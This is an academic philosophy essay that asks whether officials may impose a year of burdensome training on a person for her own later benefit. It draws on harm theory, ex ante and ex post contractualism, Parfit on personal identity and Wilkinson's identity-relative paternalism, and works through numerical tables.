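In *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, Shiffrin (2012) writes that preventing and relieving harms seems to her "at least presumptively" to matter more than providing or protecting benefits that are often greater. This wording leaves some room for exceptions.

### Harmed and better off

Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, defends a related view without tying harm to the will. She holds that an act harms a person if it causes her pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity. She compares the person's condition with a healthy state of body and mind, so an act can harm someone even when it leaves her better off than she would otherwise have been. A surgeon who cuts out a swollen appendix therefore harms the patient, but he may do it because the patient would otherwise suffer worse pain and soon die. The reasons for and against operating both concern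 harm to the same person, so we can weigh them directly.

Harman contrasts the surgery with the case of a man whom the Nazis imprisoned in a concentration camp. The experience deepened his understanding of life so much that his life went better overall than it would have otherwise, and he does not wish that they had left him alone. The Nazis still wronged him. Harman draws a distinction like Parfit's between factual and moral outweighing. The prisoner's benefits are greater than his harms, but they do not make it permissible to cause those harms.

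The example is unusual, and what the guards did was so terrible that our verdict may have nothing to do with the difference between preventing harm and adding benefit. Harman recognises that the horror is part of the explanation. She adds that preventing a worse harm of the same type can justify a harm much more easily than accompanying benefits can. She rejects the suggestion that the lack of consent was the only thing wrong, because although consent matters, so does how awful the imprisonment was to live through. She also does not think it would help if the guards had foreseen the good effects and acted for the prisoner's sake.

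Mara's officials do foresee the good effects and act for her sake, though they inflict no comparable harm. Harman asks in a note why benefits to a person sometimes seem to justify harming them, as when armies force soldiers through brutal boot camps or parents are harsh with their children, but she leaves the question open. She also thinks it is too strong to say that benefits can never make a harm permissible. So her argument gives officials a strong reason not to draft Mara, but does not show that 30 units could never be enough.

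Kamm approaches the same problem through accident law. A driver breaks the leg of a man who is on his way to the airport, and the plane the man would have caught crashes, killing everyone on board. If the driver hit him deliberately, as the only way to keep him off the plane, Kamm would judge the driver's liability against the death he prevented. If the driver was merely careless and knew nothing about the plane, she thinks he should be liable for the leg like any other careless driver, even though the victim's net gain is the same. Kamm concludes that the disaster that would have happened counts in the driver's favour only if he injured the man as part of an appropriate response to it. That response can have a selfish motive. If someone saves two passengers only because they owe him money, and unavoidably injures a third who would also have died, his liability is still judged against the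 death he prevented.

Mara's officials meet that condition, because they draft her in order to produce the gain. But Kamm also asks what kind of gain could justify an injury. Suppose the man will have a career that makes him happy only if he misses his plane, and a driver who knows this runs into him without his consent. Kamm thinks the driver has no defence, even if the flight would have led to a life of complete misery. This is stricter than Shiffrin's view seems to be, since saving someone from misery is surely preventing a harm.

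She also wonders whether harm is the right focus. If Wealthy's cubes could only ever flatten people's flowers, and he still had no right to drop them, then the special badness of harmed states would not fully explain why such gifts are wrong. Part of the objection would be that he is damaging gardens that belong to other people.

### Wrong, or permitted at a price

Even if Wealthy owes repair, it is a further question whether he was wrong to drop the gold. He may have been wrong, in which case the apology and repair are amends. Or he may have been free to drop it as long as he accepted liability for anyone he hurt. Shiffrin's principle about harms and benefits suggests that he was wrong. But when she discusses parents, she says that imposing burdens without consent is morally problematic though not always impermissible, and that having children is wrong only if the parents aren't committed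 to sharing or relieving their children's burdens.

Singh thinks that paying for an injury may be a duty and may reflect well on the person who pays, but that it does not make a wrongful injury permissible. That seems right when the payment is an afterthought. Committing to pay beforehand is a little different, because it changes what the agent is choosing to do. Even so, someone who has committed to pay you and then breaks your arm has still broken it without asking, and defending the weaker verdict requires some other reason why he may do so.

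The standard example of such a reason is a hiker's need to break into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* (Spafford 2025) adapts this case from Feinberg. Nearly everyone agrees that the hiker may break the window. Many also think she must pay for it afterwards, and take the debt as evidence that the owner kept his right although her survival overrode it. Others say the owner's right never covered such emergencies, so there was nothing to override. Similarly, one could say that a person's right not to have her arm broken has an exception for rescues but none for gifts, which would yield both of Shiffrin's verdicts.

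Spafford rejects the view that whoever infringes a right must always pay. He imagines that an unforeseeable computer fault sends you an email, apparently from a friend, permitting you to do something that turns out to be costly for her. You wrong her by doing it, but you are blameless, and Spafford thinks it would be unfair for you to bear the whole cost. This doesn't help Wealthy much, because he knew what a falling cube could do, and it would not help officials who knew Mara had not agreed.

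The hiker and the rescuer also differ in whether the person they burden is the one who benefits, and on this point Feinberg's offsetting argument keeps some of its force. The hiker breaks the cabin owner's window to save herself, while the rescuer injures the swimmer's arm to save the swimmer's own life. It is natural to think that the hiker should pay for the window, and that the swimmer has no similar claim against the rescuer.

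Eggert (2024), in *Compensating beneficiaries*, argues that people in the swimmer's position may have claims too. Her main example is a justified military rescue that destroys the homes of civilians who would otherwise have fallen victim to atrocities. Eggert holds that these civilians may still have a claim to compensation, though not necessarily against the rescuers, even if they owe their lives to the rescue. They would have been worse off without it, but she thinks we must sometimes ask instead what people *ought* to have done. Someone who ought to have prevented the danger can't defend himself by saying that the victims are better off than if nobody had come. Kamm similarly thinks the airline should pay for its passenger's broken leg, since the driver who broke it was saving the passenger from the airline's negligence.

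So the rescuer may owe the swimmer nothing, while a negligent ferry company owes her for the arm. If she simply swam out too far, she may have nobody to claim compensation from.

### Two ways to read Mara's gain

If Mara's 30 units come from a more interesting job, they are a pure benefit, and she is in Unlucky's position. But the figures would be the same if she had a painful back that already lowered her normal welfare to 16, and the training relieved the pain for fifteen years before it returned. The officials would then be doing something more like a rescue, because they would be inflicting a loss of 10 to relieve a harm of 30, as Singh's principle allows. Kamm might still object that a bad back is not a threat to life.

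The difference matters most when nobody could ask Mara. If the training treats her back, enrolling her while she is unconscious resembles pulling the swimmer out of the sea. If it only improves her career, enrolling her resembles breaking her arm to give her gold. If the officials could have asked her and did not, even treating her back pain is a poor excuse. Harman treats consent as a necessary part of many justifications, and Kamm thinks we should not interfere with a competent person's body without their consent, even to help it. If Mara refused, a surgeon would normally have to accept her answer, so calling the training a treatment does not by itself entitle the officials to override her.

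What the officials owe her also depends on the kind of gain. If the training only improved her career and the weaker verdict is correct, they must compensate her separately for the bad year, and the 30 units she gained don't count towards that compensation. Full compensation would add another 10 units and bring her total to 286. A defender of the balancing account will say that this compensates her twice. On Shiffrin's view, the career gain was a gift and she is still owed compensation for the year. If the training relieved her back pain, the officials may owe her nothing for the year. But if she hurt her back when a neglected school ceiling fell on her, whoever should have repaired the ceiling may owe her compensation for both the injury and the burden of treating it.

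## Could the person have reasonably objected to the burden in advance?

When officials decide whether to draft Mara, none of the good years has happened yet. A contractualist asks whether she could reasonably reject a principle that lets them draft her.

Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, explains how Scanlon's version of the test compares principles. You may object to a principle only because of how it affects you personally, so you can't object on behalf of a group or because the world would contain less value. You also can't reasonably reject a principle for burdening you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

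*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells Scanlon's best-known example, which shows how much contractualism differs from adding up welfare. Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of viewers. If there are enough viewers, a utilitarian who adds up their small losses has to leave Jones where he is. A contractualist compares Jones's pain with each viewer's loss separately, and so would rescue him, since no viewer loses more than fifteen minutes of the match.

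In Mara's case there is nobody to compare her with. Any complaint she has against a principle is based on everything that happens to her under it, taken together. If the gain is certain, the draft leaves her 20 units better off, so she has no complaint against it and a complaint of 20 against being left alone.

Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, a doctoral thesis on the separateness of persons, gives a reason for netting a person's burdens against her benefits. Suppose your child has a painful disability, and the only treatment means moving to the city, where the child will lose friends and the comfort of nature. You may move if the long-term benefits to the child outweigh the short-term losses. If the move would instead benefit one of your children and burden another, subtracting one total from the other is not enough, because the children's claims compete. Claims within one life do not compete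 in this way, and someone acting purely as a person's trustee can justify a burden to her by pointing to her own interests.

Steuwer adds that such a justification must be sensitive to the person's own values, so that it doesn't impede her ability to govern her life. Parents of a small child can usually meet that condition. Officials might fail to meet it if the woman they draft has told them what she wants to do with the year.

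### Prospects and outcomes

In the risky version of the draft, Mara's prospect is +14, but she loses 10 if the gain never comes. Contractualists disagree about which of these figures determines her complaint.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante answer with the case of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child, independently, a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. An ex post contractualist considers the likely outcome of the second vaccine, in which about a thousand children die. A child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child who walks on crutches, so the ex post contractualist must choose the first vaccine, although most people would choose the second.

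Frick reaches that answer by considering the children one at a time. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) illustrates the argument with a child called Ann, for whom full health is worth 10, death 0 and life with a paralysed leg 8. The safe vaccine is worth 8 to her and the risky one 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky one, and the same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, we can tell each of them that we did what was in their best interest.

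The risky draft is already a gamble involving only one person, so this reasoning applies directly. Mara could not reasonably have objected to the draft in advance, and if the gain never comes, the officials can truthfully tell her that they did what was best for her given what they knew.

An ex post contractualist who compares only the strongest complaints would also permit the draft, even though some people will lose by it. If officials draft a thousand people like Mara, about two hundred will end up 10 units worse off, but the other eight hundred would each lose 20 if the government did not draft them. The ex ante and ex post approaches lead to different verdicts only if we change the figures.

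| Total gain if it comes | Chance of the gain | Prospect for each draftee | Strongest complaint against the draft, ex post | Strongest complaint against doing nothing, ex post | Ex ante verdict | Ex post verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.8 | +14 | 10 | 20 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 15 | 0.8 | +2 | 10 | 5 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 30 | 0.2 | −4 | 10 | 20 | Forbidden | Allowed |

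At a probability of 0.8, the verdicts differ whenever the total gain is between 12.5 and 20. The last row is a problem for this simple ex post view, because the view lets officials draft people for training that will probably harm them. An ex post contractualist could avoid this by giving less weight to less probable complaints, but that brings the view closer to its rival.

Ex ante contractualists face problems too. Suikkanen describes a rule that selects a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments without their consent. Almost everyone can expect to benefit from the discoveries, so the rule improves each person's prospects. Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante approach because of rules like this, though he has since accepted it. In Rüger's counterexample, a villain holds twenty-six hostages in glass boxes. You must let him either kill Zeta, whose box is weak,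 or disfigure the other twenty-five, which would lower their welfare from 10 to 9.5. A contractualist should save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one, letting the villain kill its occupant gives each hostage a higher expected welfare, about 9.62 rather than 9.52. Rüger doesn't see why making the boxes opaque should make the killing right.

In both examples some people bear burdens so that others can benefit, so the examples aren't objections to the ex ante view of a gamble in which the same person bears the risk and stands to benefit. But a risky draft can look like such a gamble without being one. Suppose the training fails in one case out of five because of a trait that nobody can detect beforehand. As far as anyone knows, each named draftee has a 0.8 chance of gaining. Steuwer would say that the draftees with the trait already face a certain loss,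 and that we have no reason to discount it just because we don't know who they are. He gives the example of a doctor who must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients with different diseases. She shouldn't reason that each patient has an even chance of having the disease it treats, because she knows that it will help one of them and harm the other.

Steuwer agrees with Frick that the complaints should be discounted if the failures result from pure chance after the draft. So with the smaller gain of 15, he thinks officials may hold the draft if the training sometimes fails by chance, but if it fails because of a trait, the people who have that trait can reasonably object.

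Much of this disagreement disappears when Mara is the only draftee. Steuwer imagines a gas that will almost certainly harm nobody but has a tiny chance of killing everyone in California. All Californians share one fate, so the worst-off of them faces the same risk as any named individual, and it makes no difference whose complaint we discount. The same is true of Mara alone. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* supports this from the ex post side, arguing that contractualists should give priority to standpoints that we know some actual person will occupy. Among a thousand draftees somebody is practically certain to be unlucky, but if there is only Mara, there may be no unlucky draftee.

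The views still differ about what the officials owe Mara if she is unlucky. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why the victims of justified risky practices should receive compensation. On their view, if Mara's good prospects justified the training to her beforehand, she has no further complaint when it fails.

The government could promise in advance to pay compensation worth 10 units to anyone who doesn't gain. If Mara were unlucky, this would bring her back from 246 to 256, and the promise would raise her prospect from +14 to +16. An ex ante contractualist can recommend the promise because it improves her prospects, although taxpayers might object to the cost. He would find it harder to say that Mara is owed the money if she is unlucky and nobody promised it.

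### Letting each year complain

These arguments all give Mara a single complaint. Suppose instead that each year of her life has its own complaint, as if the years were different people. If the gain is certain, the training year loses 10 under the draft, and each of the next fifteen years loses 2 without it. If we compare these losses one at a time, the draft is wrong because 10 is greater than 2. It would still be wrong if the good years lasted until Mara was ninety, just as adding more viewers would make no difference in Jones's case.

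This is somewhat plausible. Imagine that an hour of Jones's electric shocks would make him enjoy football slightly more for the rest of his life. If he lived long enough, his total gains would exceed the harm of the shocks, yet it seems callous to tell him that he therefore has nothing to object to. If small gains to many people can't justify his agony, it isn't obvious why small gains on many days should. One could reply that no number of slightly better matches really makes up for the hour, so his life as a whole would not go better. But anyone who says this is rejecting the simple adding up of gains and harms, and has to explain why 30 units spread over fifteen years do make up for Mara's 10.

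The best reason to keep the person as the unit is that contractualists care about justifying acts *to* someone. Steuwer emphasises that persons can understand and respond to reasons, and can make claims on one another. Mara at twenty can do these things and a year of her life can't, but she objects as a person, and her objection is about her whole life, including her thirties.

The arguments against adding up benefits across people also don't carry over easily to a single life. C. S. Lewis, whose remarks on pain Steuwer discusses, observed that when two people have a toothache, nobody has a toothache twice as bad. Likewise, no viewer enjoys the combined pleasure of millions of viewers. But Mara herself has all fifteen of her good years. Steuwer also reports John Findlay's point that a person can view an extended period as a whole, as when we remember a holiday fondly despite a bad start.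 Nobody has such a view of several people's lives. Both replies are weaker if Mara at twenty and Mara at thirty-five are as loosely connected as Parfit thought a person at different times can be.

Brink's objection that the segments of a life overlap also applies here. If the first stage begins at twenty, the verdict depends on how long it lasts.

| Length of each stage | Complaint of the stage with the training year | Strongest complaint of a later stage | Verdict |
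| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 10 | 2 | Against the draft |
| 2 years | 8 | 4 | Against the draft |
| 3 years | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 4 years | 4 | 8 | For the draft |

The stage's starting point also matters. If the four-year stage runs from seventeen to twenty, the training year is its last, and the stage's complaint rises from 4 to 10. Anyone who uses stages needs a principled basis for dividing Mara's life, such as a real change in her character or aims, rather than her birthdays.

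A contractualist can deny that each year of a life is a separate party without having to judge Mara's complaint by her total welfare. As one person with a whole life, she can object that the year would be dreadful and that avoiding it matters more to her than having a series of slightly better years. She can also object to how the benefit reaches her.

### Drafting compared with offering

The only alternative to drafting Mara considered so far is leaving her alone. But a principle has to be defensible against every alternative, and whenever officials can speak to her, they can also offer her the training, explain it honestly and enrol her only if she says yes.

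The offer gives her the same prospect of +14 as the draft, and also lets her decide how to spend her own year. Nobody else loses anything, because the draft was meant to benefit only her. She can therefore reject a principle that allows officials to draft her. Her coming out ahead doesn't answer this objection, since she could have come out equally far ahead by accepting the offer.

In a handout for a lecture at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2022), Scanlon lists three kinds of reason people have to want such control. *Instrumental* reasons concern results, and depend on the conditions under which a person will choose. If Mara knows her own tastes, letting her decide is a good way of getting a year that suits her. *Expressive* reasons depend on the subject matter. What she does at twenty may express something about her only if she chose it, as a present expresses something about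 the giver. *Symbolic* reasons depend on social conventions. If her society expects adults to plan their own twenties, a draft marks her as someone who can't.

According to the handout, instrumental reasons seem to favour paternalism, while expressive and symbolic reasons can count against it. That fits Mara's case, where the officials know better than she does by stipulation, so her objection rests mainly on the latter two kinds. A contractualist can recognise these reasons, because being overruled affects her personally whether or not it lowers her welfare. The symbolic reason would be weaker if everyone had to train at twenty, and stronger if only people whom officials thought foolish had to.

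However, an offer gives Mara the training only if she accepts it, which weakens the objection. If nine in ten people in her position would say yes, then before anyone knows her answer the offer is worth 0.9 × 14, or 12.6, so having the choice must be worth more than 1.4 units to make up the difference. If only half would accept, it must be worth more than 7, and if she is certain to refuse, more than 14. Judged by prospects alone, then, the objection is strongest when officials don't ask a woman who would have agreed and weakest when she would have refused, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

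A contractualist who wants to explain why Mara's refusal strengthens her case needs to treat benefits she turned down differently from benefits that others kept from her. Scanlon does something like this. Voorhoeve (2007) writes in *Scanlon on substantive responsibility* that we commonly think it more urgent to prevent harms that people can't avoid by choosing appropriately than harms they can, and that Scanlon explains this by the value of having the opportunity to choose. If Mara understood the offer and declined it, she may regret her answer at thirty-five, but she can't easily complain that officials should have ignored her refusal.

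The comparison is also odd for a contractualist, because both complaints are hers. She would lose welfare under one principle and control under the other. The Greater Burden Principle, Suikkanen's name for the rule about imposing much greater burdens on others, does not cover how one person should weigh two of her own losses. It seems natural to let her weigh them, as an offer does.

A defender of the draft can reply that asking is sometimes too expensive. Frick makes a similar allowance for vaccines. If only a very expensive test could show which children a vaccine would fail to protect, he thinks we may still vaccinate them all without testing, as long as the limit on spending is justifiable. But officials have to contact Mara anyway to draft her, and asking her would add little to the expense of a year of training. The reply is stronger if the scheme can't run unless nearly everyone joins,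 but then officials would be drafting reluctant people partly for the sake of willing ones, and Mara's own good would no longer be the whole justification.

Urgency is a better reply, since it removes the offer from the list of alternatives. If Mara is unconscious on the last day for enrolment, the officials can only enrol her or leave her out. Her prospects favour enrolment, and she hasn't said anything against it. It is a further question whether we can also appeal to what she would have said. But she could still reject the rule that nobody may leave the list, because the officials could enrol her provisionally and ask her when she wakes up, which would preserve both the training and her choice. The government also created much of the urgency it appeals to if it wrote an irrevocable deadline into the scheme.

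The most serious reply is that people make predictable mistakes. If twenty-year-olds reliably overrate the misery of a hard year and underrate fifteen better ones, then Mara's choice is a poor guide to her interests, and leaving the choice to her has less instrumental value. But a poor choice may result from poor conditions. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon describes someone with a deadline who clicks "Agree" on a software update without time to read the terms. The obvious remedy is more time and a clearer explanation. Officials could let Mara talk to people who have done the training, ask her again a month later, or enrol her by default with an easy way out. Each of these measures corrects some of the error and leaves her more control than a draft, so a defender of drafting has to show that they would fail. However, a default that she never notices would be little better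 than a draft.

Suppose they do fail, and a few people still refuse and nearly all of them regret it. *The Duty Against Paternalism* holds that even defective choices deserve protection, because what matters is freedom, which people have whether or not they reason well. A contractualist doesn't have to go that far. When the error is severe and the loss ruinous, as when someone refuses an antidote because she thinks it is the poison, hardly anyone would want a principle that left the decision with her. Mara, by contrast, is giving up a moderate improvement to a tolerable life, and the fact that twenty-year-olds tend to undervalue the future doesn't show that her refusal is a mistake. She may have weighed the fifteen years correctly and still have something she would rather do at twenty.

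## Is the earlier self a separate party with claims of its own?

Treating Mara as a single party to the draft assumes that she is the same person at thirty-five as at twenty, in whatever sense matters. Parfit contrasted two views of what makes someone the same person over time. On the Simple View, identity is a further fact beyond those about body and mind, and it holds either completely or not at all. On the Complex View, which he accepted and later called reductionism, a person's survival consists in physical and psychological connections. A person is in this respect like a nation: once we know how far England's people and institutions carried on after the Norman Conquest, there is nothing left to find out about whether England survived.

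Parfit distinguished two psychological relations. *Connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. *Continuity* is a chain of such links. If Mara at thirty-five has forgotten a certain day of her training, no memory connects her with that day, but continuity of memory remains if she remembered the previous day on every day in between. Connectedness comes in degrees, because two parts of a life may share many memories, traits and plans or few. It usually weakens over time, though Parfit noted that an old man can be closer to himself as a child than to himself as a youth.

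When the psychological connections within a life are weak, Parfit found it natural to speak of earlier and later selves. He meant this as a way of describing one life, as historians speak of medieval England, and not as a claim that selves are a new kind of thing. His main example is a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit large estates in a few years. Fearing that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land to the peasants unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and makes her promise never to agree, even if he begs her. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Most of us think that a person of sound mind can always release others from promises made to him. But his wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that her cynical husband can't release her from it.

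If she is right, an earlier self can have a claim that the later self cannot give up. Parfit said only that the Complex View makes this more plausible, not that it follows from the view.

### Gains that reach someone only partly the same

Compensation has to go to the person who bore the burden. Parfit suggested that, on the Complex View, we might therefore say that a child's burden "cannot be compensated by benefits to his adult self", just as we say it cannot be compensated by benefits to a stranger.

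In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, McMahan offers a way to make this a matter of degree. He argues that how bad death is for someone at a given time depends on how much good life he loses and how strongly he would have been connected to himself at the time he enjoyed it. McMahan calls the result a time-relative interest. A fetus that dies at twenty-eight weeks loses more life than a teenager who dies, but it would have had almost no psychological links to the adult living that life, so its time-relative interest in surviving is much weaker.

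The same method works for Mara's 30 units. Suppose her connection to herself at twenty weakens by a fixed proportion every year, and each later gain counts for her at twenty only in proportion to the connection that remains.

| Yearly fall in connection | Connection left at 35 | What the 30 units are worth to Mara at 20 | Net of the training year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 30 | +20 |
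| 5% | 46% | 20.4 | +10.4 |
| 10% | 21% | 14.3 | +4.3 |
| 20% | 4% | 7.7 | −2.3 |

The draft stops being worthwhile for Mara at twenty once the connection falls by between 15 and 16 per cent a year, which would leave about 8 per cent of it at thirty-five. That would be a drastic change for a healthy adult, so weak connection probably doesn't change the result for her. It matters more when the gap is fifty years, or when the burden falls on a small child, as it did when Ivo's violin training began.

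The discount depends on how much a person changes, and only indirectly on how long she waits. It still departs from Sidgwick's requirement of equal concern for every part of a life. It also measures only what the gain is worth to Mara at twenty, whereas officials may think that 30 units matter just as much if they go to a woman she would hardly recognise.

Parfit saw that the Complex View could lead to either of two responses. We might extend the rules of fairness between people to the parts of one life, and conclude that it is unfair to burden a child for the adult's sake. Or, having decided that identity is a shallower fact than we thought, we might care less about who receives a benefit, whether within a life or across lives. Parfit thought that the Complex View supports the second response more strongly, and so favours utilitarianism.

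Neither response helps a defender of the balancing account who wants to draft Mara for her own sake but not for a stranger's. If fairness applies between the parts of her life, the draft is unfair to Mara at twenty to the extent that her later self is someone else. If it doesn't matter who benefits, the officials may draft her, but they may also draft her when all 30 units go to the stranger. To treat these cases differently, the defender needs a strong connection between Mara's earlier and later selves.

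The view that a distant later self is simply another person faces a serious difficulty. Suppose a newborn baby needs a painful operation to prevent a disease that would cripple him at forty. The baby has almost no psychological connection to the man of forty, so by McMahan's measure he has little stake in the benefit. Yet hardly anyone thinks the surgeon wrongs the baby by operating, though hardly anyone would let the surgeon cause him the same pain to save a different man of forty.

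McMahan thinks injuries before birth can be seriously wrong because they frustrate strong interests that the same individual will have later. This explains why the man of forty has a claim to protection, but not why this particular baby may bear the pain. Something other than psychological connection, perhaps the fact that the baby will become the man, seems to matter when we decide who may bear a burden for whom. Parfit dismissed bodily continuity as morally trivial in his 1973 essay, so he would have needed a different explanation. One could appeal to the parents' role as trustees for their child's whole life, but that presupposes that the whole life belongs to one beneficiary.

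### Forbidding a loan and ordering a year of training

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit concluded that it is wrong to do to one's future self what it would be wrong to do to another person, and that others ought to prevent it. His example is a boy who takes up smoking and so causes himself great suffering fifty years later. According to Wilkinson (2023), in *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*, Parfit compared such later selves to future generations, who need special protection because they have no vote. Parfit wrote that autonomy does not include "the right to impose on oneself, for no good reason ...".

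This argument supports stopping people from harming their later selves. It supports the draft much less clearly, because the draft burdens the earlier self. Suppose nobody drafts Mara, but a lender offers her money for a wonderful year at twenty, and the repayments will make each of the next fifteen years slightly worse.

| | Age 20 | Each year from 21 to 35 | Total over the 16 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
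| No loan and no training | 16 | 16 | 256 |
| She takes the loan | 26 | 14 | 236 |
| She does the training | 6 | 18 | 276 |

On the balancing account, the officials have equally good grounds for forbidding the loan and for imposing the training, since each leaves Mara 20 units better off than if they did nothing. But suppose her later self is like another person. By taking the loan, Mara at twenty would be spending money that someone else has to repay, so officials who stop her would be preventing harm to a third party. By refusing the training, she would only be declining to give up a year of her life to make someone else's tolerable life a little better, and we rarely force people to do that for others. So the more the later Mara resembles a separate person, the stronger the case for forbidding the loan and the weaker the case for imposing the training.

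This doesn't rule out every burden on an earlier self. States tax people for the benefit of strangers and draft them in wartime, so they might also be justified in burdening someone to save a distant later self from catastrophe. The comparison depends on the difference between harming someone and failing to benefit her, which is no clearer here than it was for schooling. But a defender of Mara's draft would have to show that the officials could require the same year from her for a stranger's benefit.

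### The man who rolled dice

Wilkinson, a doctor and ethicist at Oxford, develops Parfit's remarks into a principle for medicine. He challenges John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which power may be used against a competent adult's will only to prevent harm to others.

In one of Wilkinson's cases, John, a healthy fifty-year-old, collapses at a party. In his twenties he was briefly infatuated with a novel whose main character makes decisions by rolling dice, and he let the dice decide that doctors should not resuscitate him if his heart stopped. He registered this refusal with his doctor, but he gave up the dice long ago and never looked at the document again. Wilkinson compares this with a version in which John never signed anything, but his husband Michael, who has just read the same novel, rolls a die and asks the guests not to call an ambulance. Clearly someone should call one anyway.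 Wilkinson thinks the young John is in something like Michael's position in relation to the older John.

Wilkinson considers protecting near and distant selves equally, but rejects that because it would give no weight to people's own views of their interests. On his account, the moral reasons against causing harm stay equally strong however far off the harm is, while a person's self-interested reasons to avoid it weaken as her connection to the later self who will suffer it weakens. He would defer to the person's own judgment when the harm is close, but thinks the moral reasons may prevail when it falls on a later self to whom she is only weakly connected. He calls this identity-relative paternalism.

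His first formulation was that others should prevent people from doing to weakly connected future selves what it would be *wrong* to do to another person. He revised it because of a case in which Abel will probably die without part of his brother Cain's liver, and Cain, the only suitable donor, refuses. Even if Cain ought to donate, nobody may cut him open to take part of his liver. In the final version, therefore, others should prevent people from doing to such selves only what others could *rightly stop* them from doing to another person.

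The revision matters for Jenny, a pregnant woman whose baby is lying across the womb. She refuses a caesarean and plans to give birth at home, far from a hospital, without professional help. Wilkinson thinks that becoming a mother, or losing the baby, might change her so much that the woman who suffers the consequences is a distant self. He still concludes that doctors may not operate on her against her will, because they would not be allowed to do so for anyone else's sake.

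Drafting Mara resembles taking part of Cain's liver, because officials would use a year of her life to benefit someone else. Forbidding the loan resembles stopping Cain from injuring Abel. Wilkinson is more open to lighter burdens. He thinks that if a state may require vaccination to protect other people, it might also be allowed to require a vaccine against a disease that would strike the patient much later, such as cervical cancer. An injection burdens the earlier self far less than a year of training does.

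Wilkinson accepts that his principle may, oddly, give stronger grounds for interfering with a choice that leaves someone alive but damaged than with one that kills him. James, who is in his late fifties and in poor health, refuses a COVID-19 vaccine because he believes it contains a microchip. If he soon dies of the disease, there is no distant future James to suffer from his choice. If he survives with brain damage, there is. This isn't a contradiction, but such a ranking would be a weakness in a principle meant to protect people from ruinous choices.

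### Objections to Wilkinson

Schantz, in *Identity-Relative Paternalism is Internally Incoherent*, argues that identity-relative paternalism gives contradictory instructions. An acclaimed oboist has a disease that will destroy her hearing and dexterity and kill her within a year. A drug would slow these losses but shorten her life by some months. If she takes it, she may come to regret losing time with her family. If she refuses it, she may find her last months joyless without music. Schantz says that in each case the regretful later self has different priorities from the woman who chose, and so is only weakly connected to her. We would not let her shorten someone else's time with their family or deprive someone else of music. The principle therefore requires others to stop her both from taking the drug and from refusing it. Schantz thinks the problem is general because almost any important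 choice can harm a future self either way.

The charge of incoherence fails because reasons can conflict without contradicting each other. Under Wilkinson's principle, we should prevent what we could rightly stop someone from doing to others, and when every option risks harm to others, we couldn't rightly block them all. A doctor who must choose between two risky drugs for an unconscious patient has a reason against each, but nobody concludes that we should stop her from giving either one and also from giving neither. We ask which choice is worse, and if we can't tell, we leave the decision to her.

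Schantz also assumes that a change of priorities is enough to weaken the connection between earlier and later selves. McMahan discusses an atheist who will convert to Christianity at ninety and revert to atheism by ninety-five. At ninety he might hate the prospect of reverting, but McMahan suggests that he would hate it because the future atheist will be so closely related to him. If that is right, the oboist's regret a few months later doesn't make her a distant self, and the principle doesn't apply to her.

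Schantz makes a better point in answer to the reply that we could compare the likelihood and severity of the two harms. He says it is nearly impossible to predict how someone's values will change after a major event, or how much a given loss will matter to her then. This is a strong reason not to intervene in cases like the oboist's, but a much weaker one when the future is predictable. The boy who smokes, for example, is unlikely to be glad of his lung disease at sixty-five.

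Saunders, in *Paternalism, with and without identity*, presents a dilemma. If the present and future selves are different individuals, interfering may be permissible but it isn't paternalism. If they are the same individual, it is paternalism, but we can't justify it by saying that they are different individuals. This criticism of Wilkinson is partly about terminology, since he grants that a reductionist could equally well say that such interference isn't really paternalistic. Saunders also suggests that Wilkinson may escape the dilemma by appealing to Parfit's view that the connections between the selves are partial.

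The dilemma is a stronger objection to the draft. The draft's defenders want the woman of thirty-five to be the same person as Mara at twenty, so that her gains compensate for the bad year. They also want her to be someone else, so that Mara's refusal doesn't settle the matter. Partial connection doesn't solve this problem. If the connection were half as strong as it could be, the gains would still be worth 15 to Mara at twenty, and her say over her thirties might count for less. But the burden she refuses falls on her at twenty, and her authority over that year is just as strong. Weakening the connection can only reduce her right to decide for her later self, so it can't give officials the right to impose that burden.

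Other critics ask what the principle implies about self-sacrifice. If Beth gives a kidney to a stranger, a later Beth will live with one kidney and a somewhat higher risk of kidney failure. We would certainly stop someone from taking another person's kidney, so the principle seems to require us to stop Beth. Wilkinson could answer that the operation and its immediate dangers fall on a Beth who is closely connected to the donor, and that the added long-term risk is small. But if the later Beth were another person, even a small added risk of kidney failure would need her agreement. Most people think Beth may accept that risk on her own behalf, so she must have some authority over her distant future that she doesn't have over other people. This objection succeeds against a flat requirement to treat distant selves as others, but not against the weaker claim that a distant self's interests give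 us *some* extra reason to interfere.

Wilkinson's comparison with Michael invites a similar doubt. People who make medical decisions for someone else hold their power on condition that they serve that person's interests, and we overrule them when they don't. People who decide for themselves normally face no such condition. The comparison therefore assumes that the young John was only a stand-in for the older one, which is the point in dispute. Doctors also need no theory of identity to doubt that John's refusal still expresses his will, because he made it on a whim, long ago, and has since given up the habit that produced it. Dresser (2023), in *Medical choices and changing selves*, agrees that Parfit's account can contribute to the ethics of patients' choices. She has long used it to question advance directives, especially for people with dementia, and urges those who write them to consider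 the harm the documents could do.

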